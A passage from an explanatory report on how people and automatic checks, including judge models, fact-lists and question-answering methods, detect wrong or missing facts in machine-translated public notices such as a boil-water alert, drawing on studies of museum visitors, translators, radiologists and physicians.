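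The verdict on output B should name the group it fails, as in "fails for homes with infants: formula line missing". If there is no time to add the line, the city will know which 300 families to contact another way.

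## Why readers and human reviewers miss the error

A grader working from a list of crucial facts will notice that output B lacks the formula line, but a parent with a hungry baby has no such list. Even people who check texts for a living often miss a single wrong fact, for some of the same reasons.

Readers who can't check a text against its source tend to take good writing as a sign of accuracy. Earlier experiments cited in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* found that clumsy wording lowered people's trust in machine translation more than wrong meaning did, and that people used fluency as a rough guide to overall quality. This makes sense with a human translator, since someone who writes broken English may also have misunderstood the original, but a machine can get a fact wrong in fluent English.

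The correct facts around an error also make it more believable. Suppose a resident thinks a notice is equally likely to come from a careful writer, who gets 1 percent of facts wrong, or a careless one, who gets 30 percent wrong. Before reading it, the resident should put the chance that any given fact is wrong at about 16 percent. If the resident then checks nine facts and finds them all correct, the writer is almost certainly the careful one, and the chance that the tenth is wrong falls to about 2 percent. This reasoning is sound, but it can make one error more dangerous than five, because a resident who found four other mistakes in output A would probably call the city.

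In 2021 the Virginia Department of Health faced a civil rights lawsuit over its use of Google Translate for COVID-19 information. According to Axios' *Trump's English-only order* (2025), one Spanish translation described the vaccine as not necessary. The statement was plausible on an official page, and a reader who knew only Spanish could not have known that the department never wrote it.

### Museum visitors and a lost item

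*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* reports an experiment in which 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four of her Spanish messages with English translations. The visitors rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant, and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

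The first and last translations were always correct. The middle two contained errors, and each visitor saw only one kind: clumsy wording, a wrong meaning that didn't affect the choice of picture, or one that did. In one message of the last kind, the woman wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages". One picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the other showed sticky notes on which visitors could write a favourite foreign word.

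The table shows which groups rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones:

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | no | no |
| Some | 353 | yes | no |
| High | 36 | yes | yes |

The visitors without Spanish did not mark down even the clumsy translations, although English speakers had spotted the problems in a pretest. Only about 20 of them saw that kind of error, so a larger group might have shown a small effect. The result for the 353 visitors with some Spanish is more reliable. They could read part of the source in front of them but still missed the errors of meaning. A disclaimer that refers readers to the authorized English text will therefore not help many people who know only a little English.

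The type of error also had no significant effect on how confident visitors were in their choices. The researchers conclude that people without good Spanish relied on the translations mainly because they didn't know how else to decide. Visitors who had lost points to a misleading translation were more likely to report comparing the two texts, but this didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish well.

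The visitors rated how willing they would be to use the tool again on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 among those who had seen harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 after misleading errors and 2.81 after clumsy wording. These small differences suggest that clumsy but harmless wording put people off about as much as errors that sent them to the wrong place.

The museum visitors knew they had been wrong only because the experimenters told them. A family that drinks unboiled water after reading output A gets no such message, and if someone falls ill days later, they may not connect the illness with the translation. Families have more at stake than museum visitors and might read more carefully, but the researchers point out that visitors who volunteer for a language study are probably more careful than most people.

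### Translators without the source

Professional translators notice far more, but they too need the source text to catch some errors. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four of them grade machine translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators graded each text without the source and then, a week later, with it.

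The researchers counted 333 errors, of which 325, or 98 percent, were detectable from the Portuguese alone. They suggest that grading without the source could be a faster and cheaper alternative. That may be true for comparing systems, but it is unsafe for notices because graders would miss errors like the other eight.

The translation of one help page kept the statement that people can usually buy cheaper items without an account but left out the sentence that followed, "You need an eBay account to bid on an auction item." As with output B, the remaining text gave no sign of the omission. In a travel review, a "steep" mountain ridge became an "incredible" one, which sounds like ordinary enthusiasm. Six of the eight hidden errors were major, compared with 44 percent of the visible ones.

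Many of the visible errors were crude. One translation used the word for a hotel guest to mean someone shopping without an account, and another left a phrase in English. Better systems will probably eliminate such errors first. If a system made a tenth as many visible errors but just as many hidden ones, the hidden share would rise from 2 percent to about 20 percent.

A reader can still miss an error that is possible to detect. One translator marked 46 errors in 41 sentences without seeing the source, while another marked only 6 in the same sentences. With the source, the second translator marked 17. Some of that increase may come from rereading the text, since the translators always worked without the source first.

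Readers who can't check the source can sometimes catch an error because they know the subject. One system used three Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for the wall of a room, and anyone who knows what the Great Wall is could see the mistake. But a translator in another city couldn't work out from general knowledge which side of the river has unsafe water tonight.

The translators rated the time they needed at 6.5 out of 10 with the source and 3.75 without it. They saved time by skipping the comparison with the source, which is the only part of the check that would reliably catch the errors in outputs A and B.

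### Eight radiologists and the same 30 reports

Reviewers who have the source and know the subject can still disagree about which texts are safe. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) used the translation service DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English. Eight radiologists, six of them still in training, compared the translations with the originals, scored each one from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent), and corrected anything they thought was wrong. All eight read the same 30 reports, and each read another 35 alone, making 520 evaluations.

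About 65 percent of the scores were 4 or 5, and 11 percent were 1 or 2. Some of the errors were serious but looked like normal medical English. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung" (increased hardening of tissue) as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. It also translated white matter changes as "medullary" changes, which a doctor could take to mean a different part of the body.

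Of the 30 shared reports, 18 got a 1 or 2 from at least one radiologist, but only 8 got such a score from two or more. Overall agreement on the scores was 0.078, barely better than chance. The pattern of low scores was also close to random. If each radiologist had given a 1 or 2 to a random 11 percent of the reports, about 18 of the 30 would have received at least one low score and about 7 at least two. A single radiologist's score is therefore a poor guide to whether a colleague would object to the same translation.

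Agreement on the corrections looked much better. When Seibold and colleagues compared the radiologists' corrected versions in pairs, the average BLEU score was 83. The score would have been fairly high even if the radiologists had corrected different words, because they all started from the same translation and left most of it alone. Better evidence of agreement is that several radiologists often changed the same mistranslated term. A hospital would learn more by asking reviewers to mark errors than by asking them for an overall score.

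The researchers also tested whether automatic methods could find the reports that needed review. They measured how often a method ranked a report that needed review as worse than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. When one low score was enough to count a report as needing review, the methods scored between 0.51 and 0.65, and none was significantly better than guessing. But if single low scores are nearly random, no method could predict them well.

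For the eight reports with at least two low scores, the judge models did better, with 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.77 for GPT-5.1. Conventional translation metrics still did little better than guessing. Eight reports are too few for a precise estimate, and both judge models are now outdated.

Seibold and colleagues also trained a model to predict which short passages a radiologist would edit. It ranked passages that at least six radiologists had edited above other passages about 73 percent of the time. Highlighting such passages could help a busy reviewer, but the researchers haven't tested this. Highlighting could also make reviewers less careful with the rest of the text.

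### Physicians who edited around the error

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would fix errors in text they were about to send. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error.

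Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged. If that range is for individual drafts, 7 to 9 of the 20 physicians sent each draft unchanged, and at least four others edited it without fixing the error. An edited draft can therefore look checked when someone has only improved the wording. Yet 90 percent of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy, and 75 percent considered them safe to use.

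Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Judge models, by contrast, have much more trouble with omissions. The comparison is rough because there were only four faulty drafts, and the physicians were poor at finding either kind of error. Still, people may have an advantage because they know what a given kind of text should contain. A translator who has worked on other boil-water notices might wonder why this one doesn't mention infants.

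A translator checking a translation of a short notice would probably catch more errors than these physicians caught in their drafts. The notice contains every fact the translation needs, so the translator can compare the two line by line. A physician has the harder task of judging whether a reply is medically right for a particular patient.

Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. New York University researchers found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Even a short extra check could use up that saving. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the computer scientist Sarah Preum warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Her team found that adapting the drafts to each physician's writing style improved accuracy by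 33 percent and reduced editing by 26 percent. This helps, but doctors may also edit less because they miss errors that remain.

Doctors also differ in how often they correct AI-written notes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, including 141 who used AI to write notes from their consultations. Of these, 41 percent reported correcting nearly all the notes, while 16 percent reported correcting a tenth or fewer. The second group may have had better notes, or may have read them less carefully.

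### What the law requires

US law requires human review of some machine translations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in certain health programs, including those that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule for this section, a machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to services, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex, non-literal or technical (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*).

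The requirement was still in the regulations on July 20, 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. A March 2025 executive order made English the country's official language, but it applies only to federal agencies. Hospitals and local health departments that receive federal money keep their obligations, according to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*.

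However, the protection is not uniform or permanent. The insurance broker Hylant reports that a Texas judge postponed the whole rule for Texas and Montana. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* notes that most language-access requirements are regulations, which the executive branch can change.

If a local health department that receives federal money sent the boil-water notice, the rule would probably apply, because accuracy is essential. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a city water department, which may not run a health program.

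Even where the rule applies, it guarantees only that a qualified person has reviewed the translation. It doesn't specify how the translator should check the text or how many errors they must find. According to Slator, a translation-industry news site, an earlier version was slightly more explicit and required a translator who "reviewed the translation for accuracy and edited it as needed".

Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services justified the newer requirement partly with studies in which machine translation made too many errors for real use. Machine translation has improved since then, so a typical review now prevents less harm. But the remaining errors may be harder to find, because a reviewer who has seen 50 correct notices in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

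The rule also requires language services to be "accurate and timely", which may be impossible in an emergency if no translator is available. The rule allows an unqualified adult to interpret in an emergency until a qualified interpreter arrives, but it has no similar exception for unreviewed machine translations.

### When review is worth the wait

Whether a city should wait for a reviewer depends on how many errors the reviewer will catch. The earlier comparison for households that read no English assumed that a person would catch every error. The table drops that assumption but keeps the other invented numbers, including a 5 percent chance of the wrong area and an hour's delay. It shows the average loss per household:

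| Errors the reviewer catches | Review first, then send | Send first, then correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| One-third | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Nine-tenths | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| All | 2.2 | 0.3 |

If the reviewer catches a third of the errors, as the physicians did, waiting for the review is slightly worse than sending the translation with no review, which loses 5.0 points. Waiting is better than no review only if the reviewer catches more than about 41 percent of the errors. Sending the translation before the review is still better in every row, but a health department that follows the 2024 rule probably can't do this, since the rule presumably requires the review before anyone relies on the translation.

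More reviewers would help, but not very efficiently. If each one independently missed two-thirds of the errors, the city would need six to bring the chance that all of them miss a given error below 10 percent. In practice it would need more, because people tend to miss the same errors.

A better approach is to make the comparison harder to skip, for example by giving one translator the list of crucial facts from the grading procedure above. A translator who has to write "south of the river" next to "north of the river" will probably notice the error, and a blank beside the formula line would be just as obvious. None of these experiments tested such a list, but if a translator on call could complete it in five minutes, the average household would lose only about 0.2 points from the delay.

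## How well automatic checks find the error

A program can compare a notice with its translation in seconds, and it checks the fiftieth notice as thoroughly as the first. The three main methods are to ask a judge model whether the output contains an error, to answer the same questions from each text and compare the answers, and to list the source's facts and look for each one in the output.

Two rates describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Both are needed, because a check that flagged every output would catch every error but also flag every correct output.

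### Asking a judge model

The simplest check is to give a model the source text and the output and ask it a question about them. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) gave models an English sentence and its German translation and asked them to answer "ERR" if the translation had a major error, such as a change of meaning or an omission, and "NOT" if it had only minor errors or none.

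Suppose outputs A and B are German translations of the boil-water notice. A model that reads "south of the river" in output A can find the conflicting phrase in the source. Output B contains nothing that conflicts with the source, so the model will catch the omission only if it also goes through the source and notices that the formula line is missing from the translation.

Chopra and colleagues scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. They used data from the 2021 and 2022 WMT competitions and a newer collection made up largely of planted errors:

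| Model | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a prompt only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| XLM-R-large, a much smaller model | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on the planted errors but poorly on the 2021 sentences. Professional translators often disagreed about those sentences, so even an excellent detector could not have scored close to 1.

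Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, helped most with the 2022 data. The examples were about 170,000 labelled sentence pairs from the same three collections, so the model may partly have learned what errors in those collections look like. A city shouldn't expect the same gain on its own notices.

### One error per clinical note

These scores don't distinguish altered facts from missing ones. Fox and colleagues separated the two in their August 2026 study of clinical notes, which required notes known to lack a particular fact. Clinicians' own notes were not complete enough to start from. By the study's strict standard, all 98 that the researchers audited differed from the consultation transcript in at least one important way.

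The researchers therefore had models list the facts in each transcript, repair the note, and then remove, add or change one fact. Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or changed fact in the other 202.

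Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each design, the researchers calculated the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored below its clean version, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

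The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. A judge like these would probably detect the wrong area in output A but not the missing line in output B.

A city would do worse than these figures suggest, because it has no error-free version of the same note to compare with. Checking notes one at a time, the best design with a tolerable false-alarm rate flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the error-free ones. Another design flagged 42.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 32.1 percent of the error-free ones.

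Rewording the prompt helped only a little. One judge, which the researchers' company uses commercially, had the line "Omissions are NOT errors" in its prompt. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. Explicitly telling the judge to report important omissions raised detection to 25.6 percent, but the judge also flagged 12.1 percent of the clean notes with every version of the prompt.

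A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than the study's main judge. With a simple prompt that asked about missing information, Gemini flagged 19.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.1 percent of the clean ones, while the main judge flagged 4.7 and 5.7 percent. Gemini was also allowed some reasoning, which the main judge was not, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model. Gemini's score in the paired test was still much lower for missing facts (0.68) than for added or altered ones (0.96).

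Fox and colleagues cite a study of mental-health chatbots that found a gap in the opposite direction, though it used a different task and measure.

A more capable model can also seem better at finding omissions than it is. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested how well models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. For a leading model the ratio was only about 1.5, but mostly because it suggested additions more often. The researchers could not distinguish the rate at which it correctly flagged incomplete lists from the rate at which it wrongly flagged complete ones.

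### Why a missing fact is hard to see

When a fact is missing, a judge has no words to quote as the error, as it would with a wrong phrase such as "south of the river". This seems to be a problem for language models even when they are given the original.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poetry and at least 86.2 on code. Those models scored 56.9 percent lower on average when lines were missing.

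Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text a language model draws on as it processes each word. Unlike an inserted line, a missing line leaves the model nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. This fits their explanation, although a placeholder would also help a person by showing where to look. Placeholders can't help with checking a notice, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the error.

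Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, and Output B has only one gap. Fu and colleagues suggest that several missing lines in a row are easier to reproduce because the model can keep copying, whereas a single gap interrupts the copying.

Later results are mixed. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making evaluations reproducible, reports a re-run of the benchmark with an F1 of about 98.6 on poetry and 100 on numbers, so language models can detect missing lines in some kinds of text. But on code the score was only 23 or 45, depending partly on whether the prompt directed the model to the changed lines. A translation is also harder to check than a poem with lines cut out, because none of its lines match the original word for word.

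The problem also persists in images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on 452 pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. The models reported the part as not visible in 39.6 to 70.1 percent of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9 percent. Three people scored 97.6 percent. When the models were wrong, they more often described the missing part as clearly visible than as hard to see. If something similar happens with text, a judge could overlook that a boil-water notice leaves out infant formula because it expects the notice to mention it.

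### Comparing answers

A question gives the judge something specific to look for. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, built a check around this idea for people who need to send a translation but can't read the language. It has five steps:

1. List the facts in the source and drop any that the source contradicts.
2. Write questions about those facts.
3. Answer each question from the source.
4. Translate the output back into the source language and answer the same questions from that.
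5. Measure how much each pair of answers overlaps, and average the results.

For *N* questions, the score is

AskQE = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N) / N

where each *D* is the overlap between two answers. With the word-overlap measure, *D* is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 if they have no words in common.

For outputs A and B, the revealing questions are these:

| Output | Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the output |
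|---|---|---|---|
| A | Which homes must boil their water? | homes north of the river | homes south of the river |
| B | Which water should parents use for formula? | bottled water | no answer |

A city employee who reads only English could easily spot either error, but the average score is much less helpful. The two answers about the area share four of their five words, so their overlap is 0.8. If the program asks one question about each of the ten facts and the other nine answers match perfectly, output A scores 0.98. Output B scores 0.90 because its missing answer has no overlap. Output A is the more dangerous of the two but gets the better score, as it did with BLEU.

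Ki and colleagues applied the method to passages averaging about 25 words, with three or four questions each, so an error lowers the average overlap more than it would across many questions. A program could also report the lowest overlap instead of the average, or list the answers that differ.

To test the method, the researchers took COVID-19 texts with translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese and had GPT-4o introduce eight kinds of error. Five were minor: misspellings, changes of word order, synonyms, stronger or weaker adjectives and adverbs, and harmless added detail. The other three were critical: additions that changed the meaning, omissions and alterations.

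Average word overlap was highest for misspellings, at 0.815, and lowest for alterations, at 0.496, so on average the score falls as errors get more severe. But even misspellings lowered the score by nearly a fifth, probably because the extra translation changes the wording of answers that are still correct.

The gap nearly disappeared with natural errors. In biomedical translations that professionals had annotated, the average overlap was 0.736 when the worst error was neutral and 0.688 when it was critical. A city could not tell from a score of 0.71 whether the worst error in its translation was neutral or critical.

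Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject a translation. Accepting was right if the professionals had found nothing worse than a minor error. A program sorted the AskQE scores into two groups, "accept" and "reject", and 75.75 percent of its decisions were right. With the best of the other automatic scores, 68.85 percent were right.

The 75.75 percent result doesn't show that AskQE catches many serious errors, because accepting every translation would probably have done about as well. The researchers also tried a rule that rejected a translation only if the number of differing answers exceeded a limit. With a limit of five, the rule was right 74.19 percent of the time. The passages had only 3.4 questions on average, so this rule must have accepted nearly every translation. The simulation also involved no people, and the differing answers may be more useful to a person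 than to a program that averages them.

### Checking fact by fact

The third approach starts from the source and gives the judge a separate task for each fact. Fox and colleagues' version works like this:

1. A model lists the facts in the source without seeing the output.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the output and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A second check confirms the absences.
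4. The program flags the output if any critical fact is absent.

For the boil-water notice, the list would include "use bottled water for infant formula". The judge would not find this instruction in output B and would flag it as missing. In output A, a strict judge would also mark "homes north of the river must boil their water" as absent.

This check caught 24.6 percent of the clinical notes with omissions and flagged 2.7 percent of the clean ones. It caught 39.7 percent of the omissions graded critical under the rubric.

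The researchers arrived at a similar method by accident, while using a program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The winning prompt had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It worked badly at first because the judge had to answer without reasoning. When allowed to reason, the judge used this single prompt to catch 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 58.9 percent of the critical omissions, with false alarms on 6.2 percent of the clean notes.

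The single prompt costs about 5 cents per note and the fact-by-fact check 45 cents. The fact-by-fact check identifies the missing fact, while the prompt returns only a score out of 10, so someone who sees a 9 still has to reread the whole note to find out why it lost a point.

Most of the improvement came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result in the paired test rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate verdicts on a similar list raised it to 0.786.

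Averaging those verdicts lost much of the benefit. Average coverage was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. In a test on notes the researchers had set aside, a threshold on the average caught 7.6 percent of the omissions. Flagging a note when even one critical fact was absent, in effect an automatic-fail rule, caught 20.6 percent using the same verdicts, with the same false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent.

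A physician then reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact check and the best ordinary judge had disagreed. Without knowing which method had produced which verdict, the physician agreed with the fact-by-fact check on all ten. This result is encouraging, but the physician is one of the study's authors, and their company sells evaluation tools.

The fact-by-fact method's advantage over simpler checks also shrinks with a better judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the fact-by-fact method caught 22.1 percent of the omissions and a simple prompt caught 16.5 percent. Both wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of the clean notes.

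Looking for missing facts is a poor way to find added ones. If an output kept all ten facts of the notice and added "Filtered water does not need boiling", every item on the list would still be present. In the same test, the fact-by-fact check flagged only three of 20 notes with an added or altered fact. A city that used it would also need an ordinary judge, partly to be sure of catching output A. The single prompt doesn't have this weakness, and scored 0.978 on added and altered facts in the paired test.

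### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both methods fail when a fact disappears from its proper place but remains elsewhere in the text. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, a note omits an important finding from the physical examination section but still mentions it in the doctor's conclusion. Of 57 such notes, the fact-by-fact check flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate.

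Whether these notes should fail is debatable, because they lose the least information. But in 55 of 61 cases, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look. A boil-water leaflet could have the same problem if its section for parents left out the line about formula but a list of questions on the last page still mentioned bottled water. A program that checks only whether the fact is present will pass the leaflet, even though some parents will never reach the last page. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

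The rates also changed when the researchers ran the checks on 261 real notes from *One note in three* (2026), their companion study of three commercial products that write up consultations. The fact-by-fact check caught 51.7 percent of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also flagged 22.4 percent of the notes in which the earlier study had found nothing wrong. For the single prompt, the corresponding figures were 85.1 percent and 44.2 percent. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier study missed.

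With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2 percent of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 5.2 percent, close to its original performance. A city that adopts such a check should therefore use its own notices to set the threshold.

### Two other detectors

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to decide which facts matter. Their system checks summaries of hospital stays, where the source may contain hundreds of sentences. It learned from 3,500 past admissions which kinds of sentence clinicians included in their own summaries. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include, and a judge model checks whether the machine's summary covers them.

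Two clinicians reviewed the ten most important apparent omissions in each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4 percent of them, and both confirmed 28.4 percent. When a language model estimated the importance of each sentence instead, the figures were 33.2 and 6.8 percent. These figures measure how many of the flags were right. The system's detection rate is unknown because nobody read the full records to count the omissions it missed. The clinicians also weren't given any facts that the summaries did cover, so the study can't show how readily they would have confirmed a false alarm.

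A boil-water notice is short enough to check in full, so a city has less need to rank its sentences. A city that did rank them would also have to choose its training examples carefully. If staff had often left the formula line out of past text messages, a system trained on those messages would learn to rank the line as unimportant.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, check a single fact by changing it in the source. Suppose a program replaces "bottled water" with "distilled water" in the city's notice and leaves the output alone. A language model can calculate how probable the output's words are, given each version of the source. An output that mentions bottled water should become less probable after the change. Output B, which has no formula line, should be about as probable as before. The measure is

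Δ = ℓ(output | original source) − ℓ(output | changed source)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the output's tokens (words or pieces of words). A small Δ suggests that the fact is missing.

The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one summary that included a particular fact and one that left it out. They measured AUROC, the chance that the method rates a summary without the fact as more suspicious than one with it. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over several replacements for each fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four models, compared with 0.640 for the best method that used only the texts.

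Part of that success comes from wording, because the probability of a summary also changes when somebody rephrases the source without changing its meaning. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this effect, single replacements scored only 0.591 to 0.624. The method also requires somebody to name the fact beforehand, so it could help confirm that the formula line is missing, but it can't help a city that hasn't thought of infant formula.

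### How many flags are right

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of notices that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 notice in 50 lacks a crucial fact. Out of 5,000 notices, 100 are flawed and 4,900 are correct. The table applies the rates from Fox and colleagues' clinical notes:

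| Check | Flawed notices caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judge designs | 8 | 319 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt | 20 | 103 | 16% |
| Fact-by-fact check | 25 | 132 | 16% |
| Single restructured prompt | 37 | 304 | 11% |

Even with the better checks, most flags are wrong, because correct notices outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1. The best of the eight judge designs is barely better than picking notices at random, which would find a flawed one 2 percent of the time.

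Flags from the same checks are right much more often when errors are common. If a poor translation system got 1 notice in 5 wrong, 69 percent of the flags from the fact-by-fact check and 60 percent of those from the single prompt would be right. A developer who tests a check on equal numbers of good and bad translations will therefore overestimate how well it will work in practice.

Chopra and colleagues' results show the same effect with real translations. About 1 in 18 of the 2022 test sentences was bad. Judging by its published scores, GPT-4o caught nearly all of them, but only a little over a third of the sentences it flagged were bad.

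A low share of correct flags can be acceptable if each flag is quick to check. With the fact-by-fact check, a translator would look at about six flagged notices for every error found, compared with 50 if they read every notice. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so the translator only has to look for one line. With the single prompt, the translator would reread about nine notices for every error found, but would find 50% more errors.

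Unflagged notices are the greater danger. The fact-by-fact check would miss 75 of the 100 flawed notices, so about 1.6 percent of the notices it passed would still be flawed, compared with 2 percent before any check. A city that stopped reading unflagged notices would send out most of its errors. Careful people do better, but in one study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians with the source beside them found only about half of the omissions.

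These rates may be too pessimistic for a boil-water notice, which has ten facts, while a clinical note has about 38. A city employee can also list the crucial facts, so the program only has to look for each one in the 13 translations. That should make output B much easier to catch, but nobody has yet measured how much easier.
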